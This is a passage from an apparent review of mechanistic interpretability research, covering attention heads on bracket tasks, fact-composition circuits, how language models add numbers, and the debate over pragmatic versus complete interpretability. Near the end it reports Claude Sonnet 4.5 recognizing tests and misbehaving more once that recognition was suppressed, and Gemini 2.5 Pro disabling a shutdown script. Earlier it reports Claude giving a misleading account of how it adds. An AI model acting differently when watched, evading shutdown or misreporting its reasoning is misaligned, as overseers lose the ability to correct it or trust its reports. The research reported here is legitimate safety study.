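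A possible reason is that sign-matching heads attend away from the evidence that a new string breaks the nesting rule. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation. By definition, a sign-matching head then attends to other positions that are not violations. Li and colleagues conjecture that such heads either are side effects of learning the rule or malfunction on new strings.

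The reversal does not apply neatly to the forecasts, which used heads classified by their behavior on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favored violations on new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower the nesting score. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist rather than as a general result.

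Their results are also a reason not to make ablation on familiar data the only standard for an explanation. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. If so, a component that seems unnecessary in the usual tests could be essential on other inputs. Causal tests are still useful, since the discovery that some of the heads oppose the nesting rule depended on ablation.

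### Instrumentalism and realism

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting observations, while realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist. Li and colleagues accept hierarchical attention as part of their model of a network if it predicts the network's behaviour, whether or not the attention carries out the rule. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers learn from correlations between inherited traits, such as red hair and the response to painkillers, without claiming that one causes the other.

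If prediction were the only goal, however, interpretability would have no special advantage. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to forecast a reasoning model's behaviour from a single example of its written reasoning. This method offers no explanation of the behaviour, but an instrumentalist would have to prefer it wherever it predicts better than interpretability does.

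Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side and use the "no miracles" argument to defend their requirement that explanations refer to real things. The traditional form of the argument, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to support the claim that a network's activations can really represent features of the world.

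For the bracket networks, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than a realist might want. If hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule, something inside the networks probably connects the two, but the connection could be a common cause. A network that computes where the violations are could use this information both to label the string and to direct its attention. Successful forecasts are then evidence that the network represents violations, but not that the heads carry out the rule. An instrumentalist can accept this too. The practical disagreement is over how much it matters to know what produces a correlation, which matters most when conditions change and the correlation might no longer hold.

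### A circuit that explains a failure

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used a mechanism to explain why transformers succeed on one kind of new input and fail on another. They trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The facts have the form "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben's home town is Oslo", with an arbitrary symbol for each entity and relation. The networks also learned to combine two facts in one step, so that the input "Ana, boss, home town" leads to "Oslo". All the facts appeared in training, but 5% of them never appeared as part of a combination.

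The networks fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point they could answer fewer than 10% of new combinations of facts they had seen in other combinations. After about 50 times as much training, they could answer almost all of them, a delayed generalization known as grokking. They had still not learned to combine the facts they had seen only alone after two million steps.

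The same kind of network did not have this problem on a task that required comparing two entities, for example by age, after learning each entity's age as a separate fact. After long training, it could also compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the networks store facts. To combine two facts, the lower layers look up Ana's boss and produce an internal representation of Ben. The upper layers then look up Ben's home town. Since the layers do not share weights, the upper layers need their own copy of the fact about Ben. Training favours storing that copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some training combination. A fact that appears only on its own may be stored only in the lower layers, so it is not available for the second lookup. In a comparison, the lower layers look up both ages in parallel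 and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough.

The researchers already knew about the failure when they found the circuit, so the circuit explained it only after the fact. But the circuit also suggested a fix. If the upper and lower layers shared weights, a fact stored once would be available for both lookups. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share weights with the last four, the network began to combine facts it had seen only on their own, though it learned to do this much more slowly than it learned the ordinary combinations.

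### Later tests of the circuit

The circuit also implies that the failure should depend on the order of the two facts. If the fact about Ana's boss appeared only alone in training but the fact about Ben's home town appeared in other combinations, both lookups should work. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found this pattern. If a fact had appeared only alone, their networks could use it in the first lookup after enough training, but never in the second. When the researchers kept certain facts out of the second position in training, the networks failed on questions that needed them there, even though they had used those facts in the first.

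Ye and colleagues also found a step missing from the simple account of storage. Early in training, they could decode the middle entity (Ben) from the networks' activations 92% of the time, but the networks could not yet answer new combinations. The networks began to answer them when different routes to Ben produced similar internal representations, in a form the upper layers could use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain the failure in more detail. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers find the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear formula reproduced this conversion almost perfectly but worked less well for combinations, where the upper layers still have to look up a fact. When the researchers trained the upper layers further on internal representations of the isolated facts,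 without any new combinations, the networks became much better at combining those facts.

The repair has also worked in experiments. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers that run their activations through the same four layers several times. Networks that used the layers twice learned to combine isolated facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and networks that used them four times learned after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the network that uses its four layers twice, always failed.

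Wang and colleagues had attributed the failure to the ordinary transformer's lack of shared layers, but Venuto and Venuto (2026, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*) fixed it without changing the architecture. They showed the network every fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front so that the fact occupied the position of the second lookup. With 200 entities, the network then learned to combine the isolated facts perfectly. With 2,000, it improved more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

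One of their control experiments shows the limits of the original explanation. When they used the new format only for the isolated facts, the network still failed. The entity is visible in the input in this format, so the lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers don't have to store it. Someone who knew only that the upper layers lacked these facts might have expected the format to work. Venuto and Venuto think the format helps only when the other facts use it too, because those facts link the format to the combinations the network has already learned.

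### Correlates and mechanisms

Li and colleagues could trust hierarchical heads as a sign of the nesting rule because they had tested many networks that had them. Finding these heads in a different kind of network would not guarantee that it follows the rule. The circuit for combining facts, by contrast, let researchers make predictions about cases they had not tested. By considering whether each lookup would have the fact it needs, they could predict that the order of the facts would matter and that shared layers would help.

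Knowing the mechanism also seems to help predict individual answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when an 8-billion-parameter language model would answer correctly after changes to its input, such as a new language or added typos. In one task, the model judged whether a price was within a given range. The researchers took the activations that carry this judgment for a new question and inserted them into runs on questions the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer in those runs as it had given to the new question, it had probably used its normal mechanism on the new question and was likely to be right.

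When the researchers changed the currency format, this method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the best method that ignored the mechanism. The causal method did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks. It had little advantage on familiar questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, where the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism. Some activations with strong causal effects were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. A causal role therefore makes a feature more likely to be useful for forecasts but does not guarantee it.

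*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed on altered versions of it. In early trials, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rules allow any internal or external signal, so a winning method need not identify a mechanism.

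A mechanism can also distinguish networks that all pass the same test on new inputs. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with shared layers until they could combine isolated facts. In most of these networks, the researchers could decode the middle entity, which links one fact to the next, but one training scheme produced networks that answered correctly without a decodable middle entity. The researchers then taught all the networks 2,000 new facts. The networks without a decodable middle entity memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The others could immediately use a new fact in the first lookup, but failed when the second lookup needed one. A network may still use an entity that researchers can't decode, but whether they could decode it did predict which networks could combine new facts with old ones.

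Researchers who use a correlate to predict a network's behaviour need evidence that the correlation still holds under the new conditions. A description of the mechanism lets them ask which steps the new conditions would disrupt, but their prediction will still be wrong if the description leaves out a step that matters.

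## From small tasks to language models

The most complete analyses so far are of networks that do one small task, whereas the systems people use are language models with billions of weights. The usual argument for studying small networks is that researchers can understand them completely and larger networks form similar mechanisms, so methods or findings from the small networks carry over to the large ones.

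Researchers rarely understand even small networks completely, as the gaps in the analyses of modular addition and of rearranging five objects showed. They still know far more about these networks than about any language model, so the argument from small tasks to language models depends mostly on how similar the larger networks are to the small ones.

### Modular addition with pictures

One test is to keep the task and change the kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. It trained on 90% of the pairs, and the researchers kept a + b and b + a in the same set so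 that no test pair was a training pair in reverse.

The model grokked when each letter had one fixed picture. Its attention weights, and the information those weights multiplied, contained waves at only four frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9). The inputs to its MLP neurons consisted mostly of products such as cos(wa)sin(wb). The researchers estimated which directions in these inputs corresponded to the correct output picture. Along those directions, the products combined according to the identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

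They also trained the model with 256 different pictures of each letter. Here it removed the noise in many steps, with the early steps determining which letter to draw and the later ones refining the drawing. To find where this shift happened, the researchers added varying amounts of noise to a picture of a wrong answer and let the model continue from there. After a certain point, it could no longer correct the mistake. The concentration of the model's internal frequencies predicted this point well (R² = 0.84).

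The waves therefore do not depend on the network producing a list of logits. But the main analysis covers a one-layer network, and with one picture per letter, each picture enters it as a single unit, much like a symbol. The experiment finds the mechanism with a new kind of output but does not test whether it appears at a larger scale or on another task.

### Addition on a helix

Ordinary addition is a better test of whether mechanistic explanations scale to language models. These models learn to add from general text, alongside everything else, but researchers can still check every answer.

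In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights. The researchers used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a range in which each model reads a number as a single symbol. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another component grew roughly in a straight line with the number. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100 and approximated the activations for a number a as

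C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where they fitted the coefficients C to the model. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this nine-part description a generalized helix.

In the sum 36 + 59, 36 lies at 6/10 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 59 lies at 9/10. These angles add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 95/100 of a turn, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods separate these neighbors clearly. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles and differ only in the straight-line part.

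To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations at that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. They measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. With the real activations, the rise was 8.34 at the best layer. With the helix it was 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the rise was 5.16 with the helix and 6.65 with the nine directions. The model therefore probably also represents numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

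Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers held all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of that 1% with fitted waves and lines, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

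Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. The evidence for circles is good, but the evidence for the Clock is weaker. They could not isolate the step that builds the helix for a + b, and they only hypothesize that it uses the trigonometric identities. The Pizza algorithm also begins with circles for the two inputs and ends with a circle for their sum, so finding these circles does not show how a model computes the sum from the inputs. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

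### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion about GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for high accuracy.

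Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or lies within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

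They wrote a program that compared each neuron's responses with a list of possible rules, and it found a match for 91% of the most important neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a prompt, which supports the idea that the rules work together.

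This account explains how a model can generalize without relying on a single algorithm. A rule about results between 150 and 180 covers thousands of subtractions, including many that never appeared in training. The account also allows for mistakes. The researchers expected the model to fail on prompts that matched too few rules, but the failed prompts matched more rules on average than the correct ones, and the neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

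Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B during training and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The heuristics emerged gradually, whereas accuracy changes abruptly in grokking. But the first version they examined, from step 23,000, could already do arithmetic well, so they would have missed an abrupt change before then.

### Parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

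In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a third arrangement, which they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs and traced how its features (recognizable patterns of activity) influence one another. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the sum from rough values of the two numbers. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The two pathways combine to give 95.

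The last-digit pathway works like a lookup table with at most a hundred entries, and Claude also uses it outside written sums. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying a 1, so its account of its own method was misleading.

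### Where the three accounts conflict

| | Helix | Bag of heuristics | Parallel pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | neurons for properties such as evenness | a lookup table for pairs of final digits |
| Size of the answer | a line and a circle with period 100 | neurons for ranges such as 150 to 180 | rough sums |
| Combining the two numbers | rotation, by an unknown mechanism | many small contributions to the right logit | two estimates that meet in one answer |

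In all three accounts, language models use repeating patterns for the last digit and broader ones for the size of the answer. The accounts may differ partly in how they describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, so Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a heuristic, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the helix. The findings also tend to reflect the method used. Researchers who fit waves find waves, while matching neurons against a list of rules favors rules on that list, a bias that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

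The real disagreement is over how the neurons work together. If a model rotates one number's angle by another's, the same operation applies to every sum, and errors come from noise. If it relies on independent rules, its accuracy depends on how well those rules cover each sum. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of a more complex mechanism. Neither group has shown how the middle layers combine the two numbers, and Claude may work differently from the open models.

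These results partly support the claim that larger networks form similar mechanisms. Waves appear in both small and large networks, and the work on modular addition led researchers to look for them. But the small network's frequencies were arbitrary and changed with its starting weights, while the language models' periods suit the decimal system. Those periods also depend on how a model reads numbers. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must need extra steps to combine them.

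### A circuit on changed prompts

Even within one model, a finding may not carry over from one prompt to another. GPT-2 small has a circuit for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its discoverers describe three steps: it finds the names, rules out any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. The three steps then leave no name to output, but GPT-2 still favored Mary over John about 89% of the time.

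The researchers measured how far Mary's score exceeded John's, first in the whole model and then with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages.

| Times Mary's name occurs | Lead in the whole model | Lead in the circuit alone | Circuit's lead as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit succeeds on the new prompts because of how researchers test it. Some of its heads detect repeated names, and in the original analysis only the second "John" had an important connection to them. The test therefore removes the connections from all other words, including the second "Mary". The circuit can detect only that John is repeated, so it always rules out John. In the whole model, however, one of the main heads involved divides its attention between the two repeated names.

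When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections from the extra words. The connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% for the version with two Marys and 85% for the version with three. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its parts do, but the three-step description did not predict the model's behavior. An explanation drawn from one sentence pattern can include the right components and still be wrong about how the model uses them.

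### Methods that did not scale as hoped

Even if large networks contain different mechanisms, the methods developed on small ones might still work. Researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders after they produced readable features in a one-layer language model in 2023. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them and reported the results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The method scaled to frontier models and helped uncover unexpected things, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. But the team's prediction that classifiers built on these features would generalize better to new kinds of input turned out to be largely false.

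The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a harsher summary, which describes how different teams produced different maps of the same model and how a feature labeled "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

The DeepMind team now considers toy models, and even GPT-2 small, so different from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalize. The team does not rule out such projects but expects a more convincing reason for them. This comes close to rejecting the argument from small tasks, although the team objects to relying on the argument's last step without checking it.

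### The pragmatic turn

In the same post, the DeepMind team said it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. In its view, even near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding was already useful for safety. The team would therefore start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable "proxy task" for each, and try the simplest methods first.

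Its main example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, and it didn't require understanding how the model recognizes a test.

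The DeepMind team investigated another case without needing the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

The team did not say that ambitious work should stop, and it could not rule out that such work would succeed with more time. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, went further and called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

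Lindsey's approach, as the post describes it, relies more on curiosity. His team picks an interesting question or behavior and experiments freely until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them direct the research. Anthropic says it increasingly applies its methods to real models, and it has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

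Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. One reader replied to the DeepMind team that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its practical effects. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks will keep whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it adds to understanding. It also criticizes translating activations into text, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the translation, and the translation may describe thoughts the model never had.

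### The case for understanding whole networks

The most prominent recent case for complete explanations is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026 as a "working hypothesis". Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on InceptionV1 and helped convince the field that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. If that is right, researchers have to untangle a network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it.

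Cammarata now thinks the evidence for superposition was misread. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects a V shape that both share. Many other neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one meaning and gained related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

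The essay also reports new measurements. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

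From this, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, and that the work gets easier as they go because each explained neuron limits what its neighbors could be doing. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the last step of the argument, that this "might be most of what we need", which Cammarata calls highly speculative.

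If Cammarata is right that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize, a small language model might be harder to read than a large one. In 2023, Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Better tools probably explain some of the difference between this and later results, but small models may not be the natural place to start for language.

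Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. The two figures use different standards, and the second depends on how loosely a single meaning is defined. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda considers Cammarata's definition too loose and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays two further objections from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

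Nanda also worries that explanations may be incomplete. Someone might correctly label a neuron as a detector of pointed objects but miss that it forms part of a dangerous plan when combined with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects researchers to find such combinations as they map more connections, but nobody has yet produced a map complete enough to test this.

Research on addition shows that labeling a model's neurons can leave major questions about how it works unanswered. Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the important neurons in Llama3-8B with readable rules and reported similar results for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's important neurons with waves and lines, also with considerable success. The two groups still disagree about whether the model has an algorithm for adding.
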